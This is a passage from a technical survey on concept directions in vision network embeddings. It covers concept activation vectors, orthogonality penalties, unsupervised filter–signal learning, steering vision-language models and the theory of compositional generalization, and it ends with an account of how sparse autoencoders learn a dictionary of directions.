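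Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the signal direction and the filter in a small convolutional network that classified chess pieces. They had printed the word "rook" on half of the training images of rooks, and the network labeled every image with this watermark as a rook. Moving along the watermark's signal direction gave the most extreme RCAV scores, 1 for rook and −1 for bishop and knight. They subtracted this direction wherever a detector found the watermark. Accuracy on watermarked images rose from 34% to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93% to 92%. Subtracting the filter by the same rule brought no improvement, and neither did subtracting nine out of ten random directions.

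### Forcing correlated directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to remove companions from the directions themselves. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labeled attributes, beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in images of men. The pattern CAVs (differences of group means) for such attributes point in similar directions. The researchers therefore estimated all the CAVs together and added a penalty:

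$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \lambda\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

The first term is the usual least-squares error of the patterns. The rows of $C$ are the concept directions, scaled to length one, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines of the angles between them. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes the ones on the diagonal, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of what remains. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours right angles between directions. A variant puts extra weight on selected pairs of directions.

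The experiments used two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA or to classify 50 kinds of synthetic bird from FunnyBirds. In the bird images, each type of beak appeared with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the concept directions were nearly or completely orthogonal. The average AUROC for separating images with and without a concept usually rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. Among individual concepts, AUROC fell most for "young" and rose most for "pale skin". In separate tests on VGG16 and CelebA, penalty weights between 0.0001 and 1 gave orthogonal directions and a slightly higher AUROC than no penalty, but much larger weights made the AUROC collapse.

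These results do not show that the new directions are closer to the true signal directions. Two estimated patterns can overlap because the concepts occur together in the images or because the network represents them along overlapping directions, and the penalty treats both cases alike. The table shows the penalty's effect in two dimensions, assuming both patterns turn by the same amount until they are perpendicular. It lists angles in degrees from the first axis, with the fur direction first.

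| Situation | True signal directions | Estimated patterns | After forcing a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.5, equal variances | 0, 90 | 27, 63 | 0, 90 |
| Correlation 0.5, grass has four times the variance | 0, 90 | 45, 76 | 15, 105 |
| No correlation, overlapping signals | 0, 45 | 0, 45 | −22.5, 67.5 |

In the first row, the penalty fully corrects the estimate. In the second, it greatly improves the fur direction but makes the grass direction slightly worse. In the third, both estimates were already correct, and the penalty moves them away from the true directions.

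The damage in the third row would not show up in the AUROC. The exact filter for fur there lies at −45 degrees, so turning the pattern to −22.5 degrees moves it halfway to the filter, where it separates images better. This may partly explain why a weak penalty raised the AUROC. Erogullari and colleagues attribute the rise to estimating all the directions together. A better test would compare the directions with pairs of images that differ in only one concept, as Pahde and colleagues did.

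Their experiments on editing embeddings give more direct evidence that the orthogonal direction helps. They used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can turn an edited embedding back into a picture. Adding the ordinary "necktie" direction also produced mustaches and eyeglasses. The orthogonal direction added a necktie and changed the rest of the picture less, though these were selected examples.

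In a controlled test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from the embeddings of a VGG16 model helped a little on timestamped images but substantially lowered accuracy on clean ones. When they subtracted the orthogonal direction instead, the model did well on both. Because the researchers created the correlation between timestamp and box, this test resembles the first two rows of the table more than the third.

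### Learning filters and signal directions in pairs

An exact filter must be orthogonal to the signal directions of the other concepts, but not necessarily to their filters. In the worked example, the exact filters for fur and grass are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are 135 degrees apart. A 2023 method by Doumanoglou and colleagues, Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction, required all filters to be orthogonal to one another, so it would have excluded this pair. Their 2025 method drops this requirement and learns a signal direction along with each filter.

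The method works without concept labels. It trains a set of detectors, each with a filter $w_i$ and a threshold $b_i$, on the embeddings of image patches. The sigmoid function converts $\langle w_i, x\rangle - b_i$ into a membership between 0 and 1, so each detector defines a cluster of patches. Five losses shape the clusters:

- The sparsity loss rescales a patch's memberships to add up to 1 and penalises their entropy, which is zero if the patch belongs to a single cluster. A new version gives more weight to patches that belong to many clusters.
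- The maximum activation loss pushes a patch's strongest memberships towards 1.
- The maximum margin loss penalises long filters, which favours a wide gap between members and non-members.
- The inactive classifier loss penalises clusters with too few patches.
- The excessively active classifier loss, also new, penalises clusters with too many.

The method estimates a signal direction using the formula for the pattern, with the detector's output in place of the unknown amount of the concept. It uses only patches in which the detector finds the concept, because many concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car usually does not show a tree, so the pattern for "car" across all patches contains some of the "tree" direction with a minus sign. Using only patches that show cars removes this source of correlation, but others can remain, for instance if most of the cars are red.

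A further loss links the filters to the estimated signal directions $\hat s_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{fso} = \sqrt{\text{E}_{i,j}\bigl[(1 - \delta_{ij})\cos^2(w_i, \hat s_j)\bigr]}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so the loss covers every pairing of a filter with another concept's signal direction. It is zero when no filter responds to any other learned concept, even if the signal directions overlap with one another. The loss does not cover distractors outside the learned set.

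The last component, uncertainty region alignment, shifts each patch embedding until every detector is exactly at its threshold, then feeds the result to the rest of the network. Training favours directions that make the resulting prediction as uncertain as possible. This assumes that when the evidence for every concept is ambiguous, the network should rate all classes as equally likely. The assumption may fail if the network defaults to one class, such as a very common one.

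The unconstrained shift moves the embedding to the nearest point where all detectors are at their thresholds. The constrained shift may move it only along weighted sums of the signal directions. For example, take the embedding $(5, 3)$, which contains 2 units of fur and 3 of grass, and suppose the only detector is for fur and has a threshold of 1. The unconstrained shift leads to $(4.5, 3.5)$, which reduces fur to 1 unit but also raises grass to 3.5. The constrained shift subtracts one unit of the fur direction and leads to $(4, 3)$, which leaves the grass unchanged.

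The method minimises the sparsity and alignment losses while keeping the other losses below chosen limits. Only the constrained version includes the filter-signal loss, and the main experiments use the unconstrained version.

### Synthetic data and five convolutional networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial embeddings with eight dimensions, three concepts and two distractors. Each patch belonged to exactly one concept, whose amount was between 2.75 and 5, while the amounts of the other two were between 0 and 2.25. With these ranges, the correlation between any two concepts is −0.40. The pattern for the first concept, computed from all patches, is therefore $s_1 - 0.4\,(s_2 + s_3)$, even if the concept's true amounts are known.

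The learned signal directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, and the detectors identified all three concepts without error. The typical error in the amounts was 0.06, compared with 0.31 without the filter-signal loss. The filters also became orthogonal to the distractors, although no loss required it. Doumanoglou and colleagues ruled out two older methods by argument, without running them. They rejected principal component analysis (PCA) because it finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, and the true directions were not orthogonal. They rejected non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) because the true directions had some negative entries, which it does not allow. The test favours the new method because the data followed its model exactly and there was a clear gap between the two ranges of amounts.

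They then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five convolutional networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 and VGG16). They tested no vision transformers and never used more directions than the layer had dimensions. They used labeled images only afterwards, to name each detector after the concept it matched best and to score it. The table shows the results for 448 directions in ResNet18, which has 512 dimensions at that layer.

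| Method | Patches in any cluster | Clusters per patch | Precision | Recall | Different concepts named | Average size of RCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 75% | 8.89 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 51% | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 194 | 0.69 |
| Pairs, unconstrained | 86% | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 222 | 0.59 |
| Pairs, constrained | 86% | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 223 | 0.61 |

Precision is the share of a detector's selected patches that show its concept, and recall is the share of the concept's patches that it finds. When the new detectors select a patch, they are rarely wrong, but they miss nearly four fifths of the patches that show the concept. Supervised detectors for the same network had similar precision and a recall of 0.60. The advantage over the older methods varied by network. In VGG16, precision was about the same as with NMF, while in EfficientNet it was 0.76 with the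 unconstrained version and 0.28 with PCA.

The methods rank in almost the reverse order on the RCAV scores in the last column. PCA directions influenced ResNet18's output the most but matched named concepts worst, probably because each one mixes several concepts that matter for many classes. A direction's influence on the output is therefore no evidence that it represents a single concept.

Dropping the orthogonality of the filters improved some measures and worsened others. In ResNet18, without uncertainty region alignment, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.83 but recall fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The detectors covered a wider variety of concepts, but their total segmentation score was lower.

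Doumanoglou and colleagues checked the signal directions in real networks by altering an image's pixels step by step to increase a detector's output, then fitting a line to the path of the embeddings. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned signal directions had a cosine above 0.7 with this line. That is much higher than expected by chance in hundreds of dimensions, but it still allows angles of up to about 45 degrees.

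### Directions across the layers of a vision transformer

A direction estimated at one layer may not work at another. A transformer layer adds its output to the embedding, so a concept vector could pass through unchanged, but the layer's output also depends on that vector, and the layer may represent the concept differently. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) examined this in a vision transformer trained to classify the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, using one token per image at each layer.

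Walker compared ordinary filter CAVs with a new type of vector, the concept boundary vector. For two classes such as automobile and horse, the method finds pairs of embeddings from opposite classes that lie close together. It scales the difference within each pair to length one and finds the vector with the highest average cosine to these differences. Like the filter of a support vector machine, this vector depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the concept boundary vector raised the target class's score more than the ordinary CAV did for almost every pair of digits.

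To compare two layers of the vision transformer, Walker added the earlier layer's concept vector to an embedding and ran it through the layers in between. The consistency error is the distance between the resulting embedding and the later layer's embedding with a concept vector added there. For the four pairs of classes shown, the error peaked around layers 5 and 6 and was lowest near the last layer. A classifier could already distinguish the classes fairly well by layer 6. Walker suggests that the middle layers separate finer details and the later ones refine them.

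The result supports estimating and testing a direction at the same layer, but it does not isolate how much the direction rotates between layers. The added vectors were as long as an average embedding, so the error also reflects how the layers respond to a very large change. The experiment covers only one model, and it uses object classes rather than concepts such as fur.

### Reading visual embeddings through a language model

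Some vision-language models pass the tokens of an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, derive concept directions from the way the language model reads these tokens. They ask a fixed question, such as which word best describes the colour of an object, and approximate the model's answer by a linear function of the object's average visual token $\bar v$:

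$$z_t = \langle u_t, J(\bar v - \bar v_0)\rangle = \langle J^\top u_t,\, \bar v - \bar v_0\rangle$$

Here $u_t$ is the language model's output direction for the word $t$, and $z_t$ is the word's score. The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's internal answer with respect to $\bar v$, averaged over several images. The vector $\bar v_0$ is the average visual token of those images. $J^\top u_{\text{yellow}}$ is therefore a filter for "yellow", derived from the model's computation rather than from concept labels. The same $J$ gives a filter for every other word, including the names of colours that appear in none of the images.

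De Senneville and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B with photographs of labelled objects. With 16 images for each of four colours, it chose the correct colour 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary probe and 90.0% for the full model. For 27 colours not used in the estimation, its accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 72.1% for the full model. The ordinary probe did better on object names, with 86.8% against the method's 78.7%. They explain that a probe trained on few images relies on the most prominent information in the embedding, the object's identity, which helps with names but makes the probe poor at identifying colour.

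Another experiment tested whether the directions change the model's answers. Adding the difference between two colour directions to an object's tokens made the model name the new colour in 83.5% of cases. The test used a different question from the one used to estimate the directions. With directions from a probe trained on 256 images per colour, the model named the new colour in 57.0% of cases, and with the difference between class means, which is a pattern, it did so in 39.8%.

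The pattern also had the most side effects. When each method was strong enough to succeed 40% of the time, steering colour, material, shape or activity changed the model's name for the object in 23.1% of cases with the pattern, 10.9% with the probe and 8.7% with the new method. A clean signal direction should have had the fewest side effects. The patterns probably also included features that occur alongside the concept, since yellow objects in photographs differ from red ones in more than colour.

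The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its steering vector follows the gradient of the model's answer. If the linear approximation is accurate, no other change of the same length shifts the answer more. Adversarial examples exploit the same property, and de Senneville and colleagues found that their method makes such attacks easier. Successful steering therefore shows that the language model responds to the direction, but not that real yellow paint moves the embedding along it.

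They came closer to testing that with synthetic images whose colour changed gradually from yellow to red. The embeddings moved along a straight line when projected onto the directions for the two colours. This is consistent with a single colour axis, but the projection hides any movement in the other dimensions.

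## How far trained models keep different concepts orthogonal

Concept directions are easiest to check on images in which every value of one concept occurs with every value of the others, such as ten colours at each of ten positions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) used such images to test 28 vision transformers and found that the directions for different concepts were only partly orthogonal. They also proved that, under certain idealised conditions, these directions must be orthogonal if a model's probes always work on new combinations of familiar concepts.

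### Embeddings as sums of one vector per concept

Suppose a set of images differs in $k$ concepts, and let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ list the values of these concepts in one image. The embeddings have a linear factorization if there is a vector $u_{i,v}$ for each value $v$ of each concept $i$ such that

$$x_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}$$

for every combination. With ten colours and ten positions, 20 vectors then account for 100 embeddings. This is the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, extended to concepts with several values. Red, blue and green don't have to lie along one line, because each has its own vector. For a yes-or-no concept, the difference $u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}$ is the signal direction.

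Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that embeddings factorize in this way exactly when changing one concept shifts the embedding by the same vector whatever the values of the others. The individual vectors are not unique, because adding a vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every position vector leaves every sum unchanged. They become unique if each concept's vectors must sum to zero and the overall mean is a separate term.

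When embeddings factorize exactly, averaging recovers the vector for each concept. For example, the vector for "red" is the mean embedding of red things minus the mean of all embeddings. When they do not factorize exactly, the same averages give the factorized set of embeddings closest to the originals in squared distance.

Suppose the signal direction is $(1, 0)$ for fur and $(1, 1)$ for grass. The four embeddings are then $(0, 0)$ for neither, $(1, 0)$ for fur, $(1, 1)$ for grass and $(2, 1)$ for both. The mean is $(1.5, 0.5)$ with fur and $(0.5, 0.5)$ without it. The difference, which is the pattern for fur, is $(1, 0)$, the correct signal direction. Grass does not contribute to it because each combination of fur and grass appears once, which makes the two uncorrelated.

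Trager and colleagues applied the method to captions in CLIP's text network. Averaging over many green objects gives a vector for the colour, even though "green house" alone can suggest a building for plants. On MIT-States, a collection of images labelled with an attribute and an object, they replaced the embeddings of 28,175 captions with sums of vectors from a set of 360. The share of images assigned the right pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a collection of shoe images, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. They also proved that caption embeddings factorize exactly if and only if the concepts are independent given the image under CLIP's probabilities.

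### Training on part of the grid

Nobody can collect images of every combination of concepts, so a probe has to work on combinations that were missing from its training set. Uselis and colleagues ask what embeddings would make this possible. They keep the image network frozen, assume one embedding per combination and train a linear probe for each concept. They then set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some region of the embedding space exists where the probes give exactly those values.
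- Transferability: whichever valid training set the probes learn from, they classify every combination correctly, including those they have not seen.
- Stability: probes trained on different valid sets assign the same probabilities to every image.

Transferability already implies divisibility, but divisibility alone is enough to limit how many concepts fit into the space.

The theorem covers $k$ yes-or-no concepts, which have $2^k$ combinations, and two definitions of a valid training set. Under the first, any set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, just over half of the total, is valid. Under the second, a valid set has only $k + 1$ combinations: an anchor and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one concept. Under either definition, the three requirements imply that the embeddings factorize and that the signal directions of different concepts are orthogonal.

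The proof depends on which of the many perfectly separating filters training finds. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training logistic regression without a penalty turns the filter towards the maximum-margin filter, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. The maximum-margin filter points along the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its examples, and the boundary cuts this line in half.

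With two concepts, both definitions allow any three of the four combinations. The table shows the fur filter for each choice of three, scaled so that the nearest examples score 1 and −1. The second and third columns use the overlapping directions from the example above. The last column replaces the grass direction with $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to fur.

| Image missing from training | Filter when grass is (1, 1) | Missing image classified | Filter when grass is (0, 1) |
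|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and grass | (2, −2) | correctly | (2, 0) |
| Neither | (2, −2) | correctly | (2, 0) |
| Fur only | (2, 0) | wrongly | (2, 0) |
| Grass only | (2, 0) | wrongly | (2, 0) |

Linear factorization alone is not enough for transfer. An exact fur filter exists whether the concept directions overlap or are perpendicular, but when they overlap, training finds it from only two of the four training sets. If the image showing only grass is left out, the first entry of the embedding separates fur from no fur by a wider margin than the exact filter does, so the probe uses that entry and later mistakes grass for fur. When the directions are perpendicular, training finds the same filter from all four sets, and the probe classifies every left-out image correctly.

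### Why the requirements force right angles

The proof is simplest for the small training sets. Let $w_i$ be the maximum-margin filter for concept $i$, again scaled so that the nearest examples score 1 and −1 with the bias included. The shortest line between the classes is then the vector $2w_i/\|w_i\|^2$.

1. Pick any combination and any concept $i$, and use the training set whose anchor differs from this combination only in concept $i$. The chosen combination is then the only example of its class. A lone example is always the nearest one, so it scores exactly 1 or −1. Stability makes the filter the same for every training set, so every embedding in the grid scores exactly 1 or −1 for every concept. In other words, every training point is a support vector, an example that lies exactly on the margin.
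2. Let $x$ be an embedding with concept $i$ and $x'$ the embedding that differs from it only in lacking $i$. When $x$ is the lone example, the nearest point of the other class is $y = x - 2w_i/\|w_i\|^2$. This point is a weighted average of $x'$ and the embeddings that differ from $x'$ in one further concept.
3. Take another concept $j$, for which $x$ and $x'$ both score $t$, either 1 or −1. Only one embedding in the average has the opposite value of $j$. If its weight is $\lambda$, then $y$ scores $(1 - 2\lambda)t$, so moving from $x$ to $y$ changes the score for $j$ by $-2\lambda t$.
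4. Now swap the roles and make $x'$ the lone example. The move to the nearest point has the same length and the opposite direction, and it changes the score for $j$ by $-2\gamma t$ for some weight $\gamma$. Opposite moves have opposite effects, so $\lambda + \gamma = 0$. Weights cannot be negative, so both are zero.
5. This holds for every other concept, which leaves all the weight on $x'$. The nearest point is $x'$ itself, and

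$$x - x' = \frac{2w_i}{\|w_i\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the other concepts, so adding concept $i$ shifts the embedding by the same vector in every combination, which is linear factorization. Steps 3 and 4 also show that this shift leaves the score for $j$ unchanged, so $w_j$ is orthogonal to the shift, and the signal directions of $i$ and $j$ are orthogonal too.

The equation makes the signal direction parallel to the filter, as expected when every distractor is orthogonal to the signal. The filter's length differs from the earlier exact filter's by a factor of two only because the scores run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

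The converse is also true. Suppose the embeddings factorize with orthogonal signal directions. The grid consists of $2^{k-1}$ pairs that differ only in concept $i$, so any training set with more than $2^{k-1}$ members contains at least one complete pair. The small training sets contain one by construction. A complete pair is as close as the two classes can get, because differences in other concepts are orthogonal to the difference within the pair and can only add distance. All of these training sets therefore give the same maximum-margin filter.

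### At least one dimension per concept

However a model arranges its embeddings, reading all combinations of $k$ concepts with linear probes takes at least $k$ dimensions. For yes-or-no concepts, each probe cuts the space along a flat boundary, and the $k$ boundaries have to produce $2^k$ regions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for three concepts. In general, $k$ boundaries in $d$ dimensions produce at most

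$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d$ is smaller than $k$. If the concepts have more values, the same argument applies to any two values of each.

The bound does not grow with the number of values each concept can take. For instance, ten positions can sit at the points 1 to 10 on a single line, and a probe that gives position $j$ the score $2jx - j^2$ at point $x$ then picks the position nearest to $x$. More dimensions are needed if the right value must always get one fixed score and every wrong value another. In that case, $k$ concepts with $n$ values each require $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions, so six concepts with ten values each need 55 dimensions instead of 6.

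Uselis and colleagues tested how many dimensions common loss functions need by optimising the embeddings and probes directly, without an image network. A loss that compares the values of a concept with one another, as in CLIP, needed close to $k$ dimensions. One that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question, as in SigLIP, needed about $2k$. Most of the resulting embeddings had a linear-factorization $R^2$ of at least 0.7. This training used all the combinations of concept values, or a large random sample of them, so the results are weak evidence of how networks handle unseen combinations.

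### Measurements in trained models

The 28 models include several versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Uselis and colleagues tested them on three datasets, each with one image for every combination:

- PUG-Animal has 39,168 computer-generated pictures of 68 animals on 64 backgrounds, in three sizes and three textures.
- dSprites has 180,000 pictures of simple flat shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation, colour and horizontal and vertical position.
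- MPI3D has 64,800 photographs of an object on a robot arm. They vary in the object's colour, shape and size, the height of the camera, the background colour and the positions of the arm's two axes.

The researchers estimated the vector for each value by averaging, as in the example with fur, and added the vectors up to predict each embedding. They measured the fit with $R^2$, computed over whole embeddings instead of the amount of one concept. Before computing it, they projected the embeddings onto the span of the trained probes' weight vectors, which discards information unrelated to the dataset's concepts. They then whitened the result, rescaling it to vary equally in all directions. Without whitening, one strong concept can hide a poor fit for the rest. In one of their constructed examples, the embeddings contain no information about the second of two concepts, yet $R^2$ is 0.99 before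 whitening and 0.56 after.

The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the untrained baseline between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. In the trained models, sums of concept vectors thus account for roughly half of the whitened variance. Whitening gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones, so the non-additive share of the original variance could be smaller or larger. The unexplained variance was spread over many directions, with no small group standing out.

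To measure orthogonality, the researchers returned to the original embeddings. They subtracted each concept's mean from the vectors of its values and averaged the absolute cosines between the results:

| Comparison | Trained models | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Values of different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Values of the same concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | also higher than across concepts |

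If seven yes-or-no concepts had signal directions of length one and the cosine between every pair was 0.1, the exact filter for each concept would lie about 12 degrees from its signal direction. The directions for reading and writing a concept would then be close, as long as no other distractors interfered.

The gap between the two rows of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because subtracting the mean forces the vectors of each concept to add up to zero. If a concept has two values, their vectors must then point in opposite directions, which gives an absolute cosine of 1. Three evenly spread vectors give 0.5. Several concepts in PUG-Animal and MPI3D have only two or three values. Concepts such as size also have high cosines because the vectors for their values lie nearly along one line, but this doesn't make them separate from other concepts.

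Subtracting the mean has almost no effect on the cosines in ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, because Uselis and colleagues used 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. Many adjective-noun pairs are missing, so they estimated all the vectors together by solving a system of linear equations. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the average cosine was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. Different concepts are still closer to orthogonal than values of the same concept, but not by much.

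The untrained network is also an imperfect baseline because its embeddings probably vary along only a few directions, which makes any two concepts overlap. On ImageNet-AO, its average cosine was 0.49 both within and across concepts, almost exactly what unrelated directions would have in three dimensions. Training may therefore lower the cosines just by spreading the embeddings over more dimensions, without separating concepts in particular. Unrelated directions spread evenly over 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of 0.03, lower than the trained models' average.

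### Factorization and accuracy on new combinations

Uselis and colleagues then tested whether models with a higher $R^2$ generalise better. They trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and measured average accuracy on combinations left out of training. On all three datasets, models with a higher $R^2$ tended to be more accurate, and the untrained network had the lowest $R^2$ and accuracy. The relationship also held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where most models were already near perfect. It also held on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when they used caption embeddings from CLIP-type models as probes.

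This correlation does not show that factorization causes better accuracy. More training or better data could improve both measures for separate reasons. Both measures also depend on the same probes, since the researchers computed $R^2$ only within the probes' span. A causal test would change how additive a model's embeddings are while keeping everything else fixed.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of images, the diversity of concepts and the share of concept combinations that networks saw in training. Generalization depended on diversity rather than on the number of images, and training on more of the combinations led networks to form additive embeddings. *Beyond Decodability* reports that linear probes can often read concepts from networks trained from scratch even when the embeddings lack this additive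 structure, which emerged only with very diverse data. Because these experiments control the training data, they make it more plausible that additive structure causes generalization, and proofs show that it can be enough for generalization. But training on more combinations could also improve accuracy in ways that don't depend on additive structure.

### How far the theorem applies

Stability is the least realistic of the three requirements. When a boundary separates the classes perfectly, no finite filter minimises the logistic loss. The filter keeps growing during training and only its direction settles (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), which Soudry and colleagues showed happens very slowly. Two probes trained on different combinations will therefore rarely assign exactly the same probabilities.

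The proof does not need equal probabilities if every valid training set gives the same boundary for each concept. If a class has only one training example, that example and the nearest point of the other class are equally far from the boundary, and no training example of the other class can be closer. Comparing all the training sets this way shows that every embedding is equally far from the boundary, which is all step 1 has to establish. Stability of the boundaries is still a strict condition. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work, so the theorem does not predict how close to orthogonal the directions must be when the boundaries shift slightly.

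The conclusion fails without any form of stability, because perfect classification only requires each embedding to lie in the right region. One can usually move embeddings within their regions until no set of concept vectors adds up to them. Uselis and colleagues constructed such examples with whitened $R^2$ scores as low as 0.32.

The theorem and the measurements also concern somewhat different situations. The theorem is about yes-or-no concepts, while most concepts in the datasets have more than two values. It assumes one embedding per combination and a frozen image network, so it doesn't explain why training CLIP or DINO would produce orthogonal directions. It describes models whose probes never fail on new combinations, which real models don't achieve, so an $R^2$ of 0.5 does not contradict it.

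The main datasets are highly controlled, with a single object per image and between four and seven concepts, so they can't test whether embeddings record which concepts belong to which object. If the embedding of a scene with several objects were just the sum of its concept vectors, a red square next to a blue circle would have the same embedding as a blue square next to a red circle. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that sums of one vector per object approximate CLIP's image embeddings of such scenes fairly well, with $R^2$ scores of 0.75 and 0.84. The object vectors in turn break down into concept vectors, but this second step cannot be exact, because CLIP's image embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

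### A few orthogonal concepts among many

A model can keep the concepts in a small grid exactly orthogonal and still use superposition overall. MPI3D varies seven concepts. Other concepts that the model can represent, such as fur or grass, are either absent from the images or nearly the same in all of them. Their directions therefore have little or no effect on the differences between embeddings, and the theorem does not limit how much they overlap with the seven concept directions or with one another.

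Reserving a few dimensions for some concepts barely raises the lower bound on coherence among the rest. If seven directions in a 768-dimensional embedding were exactly orthogonal to one another and to 31,993 others, the others would have to share 761 dimensions. The Welch bound on their coherence would be 0.0358, compared with 0.0356 for 32,000 directions in the full space.

The theorem would rule out superposition only if its requirements applied to all concepts at once. For linear probes to read every combination of 32,000 concepts correctly, the embedding would need at least 32,000 dimensions. But each real image contains only a few of these concepts, and only a small fraction of the possible combinations occur. Superposition relies on this sparsity. A network could therefore keep concepts that vary freely in most images, such as position and size, close to orthogonal while rarer ones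 share the remaining space. The measurements are consistent with this arrangement but cover too few concepts to test it.

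## Learning a dictionary of directions with sparse autoencoders

With labelled images, researchers can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them. Researchers train an SAE and then look at the images that activate each direction to work out what it might represent. The method is based on the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but it produces a dictionary even if the hypothesis is false.

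### From an embedding to a code and back

An SAE processes an embedding $x$ in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for each direction, $v_i = \langle w_i, x - b\rangle + b_i$. The vector $w_i$ is one row of the encoder, $b$ is a vector shared by all embeddings, and the number $b_i$ sets how easily the direction becomes active.
2. A nonlinear step turns the scores into the code $z$, most of whose entries are zero. In the simplest design this step is a ReLU, $z_i = \max(0, v_i)$.
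3. The decoder multiplies each entry of the code by its atom, a learned direction $d_i$, and adds up the results: $\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$.

Training adjusts the encoder, the atoms and the biases together to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the code towards zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of this kind with 24,576 atoms on patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2.

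Designers usually limit the atoms to length one. Otherwise the network could double every atom and halve every code, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks the code. For a single atom of length one and a true amount $\alpha$, the code $z$ that minimises $(\alpha - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $\alpha - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore underestimates the amount by $\lambda/2$, and it outputs zero when the true amount is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

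*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that several older methods solve the same problem under different constraints. All of them approximate a table of embeddings $A$ by a product $ZD$ of codes $Z$ and atoms $D$. K-means clustering allows one atom per embedding, PCA requires orthogonal atoms, and NMF forbids negative entries. SAEs are attractive mainly because they train in batches like other networks, so they can learn from hundreds of millions of tokens. However, an SAE finds the code crudely, with only one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step, whereas basis pursuit searches for the directions that best explain an embedding.

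### Encoder rows as filters, atoms as signal directions

When the codes are fixed, the atoms that minimise the reconstruction error are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the embedding on all the codes at once. This is the pattern computed for many concepts together. If the codes equal the true amounts of the concepts, the regression recovers the signal directions even when the concepts are correlated, as long as no concept's amount is a weighted sum of the others.

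If the atoms are fixed and equal to the signal directions, the encoder row $w_i$ must be an exact filter to return the correct amount of concept $i$. It must satisfy $\langle w_i, d_i\rangle = 1$ and be orthogonal to every other atom that might be active. With fur along $(1, 0)$ and grass along $(1, 1)$, the encoder rows are $(1, -1)$ for fur and $(0, 1)$ for grass. The embedding $(5, 3)$ then gets the codes 2 for fur and 3 for grass, and the decoder returns $2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1) = (5, 3)$.

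Some SAEs tie the encoder and decoder weights, using each atom as its own encoder row. With the unit-length atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, the codes for $(5, 3)$ are 5 and 5.66, and the reconstruction is $(9, 4)$. Each code includes interference from the other concept, and a bias can remove only small interference. Tying therefore works well only when atoms that are active together are nearly orthogonal.

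With 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, no choice of encoder rows can satisfy all the conditions for an exact filter. Each row of a separate encoder can still cancel interference from the atoms that most often occur with its own, leaving the rest to the nonlinear step. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe their own SAE, which fixes $\langle w_i, d_i\rangle$ at 1, the first of these conditions. They report that it reconstructs embeddings better, leaves fewer atoms unused and gives more consistent dictionaries.

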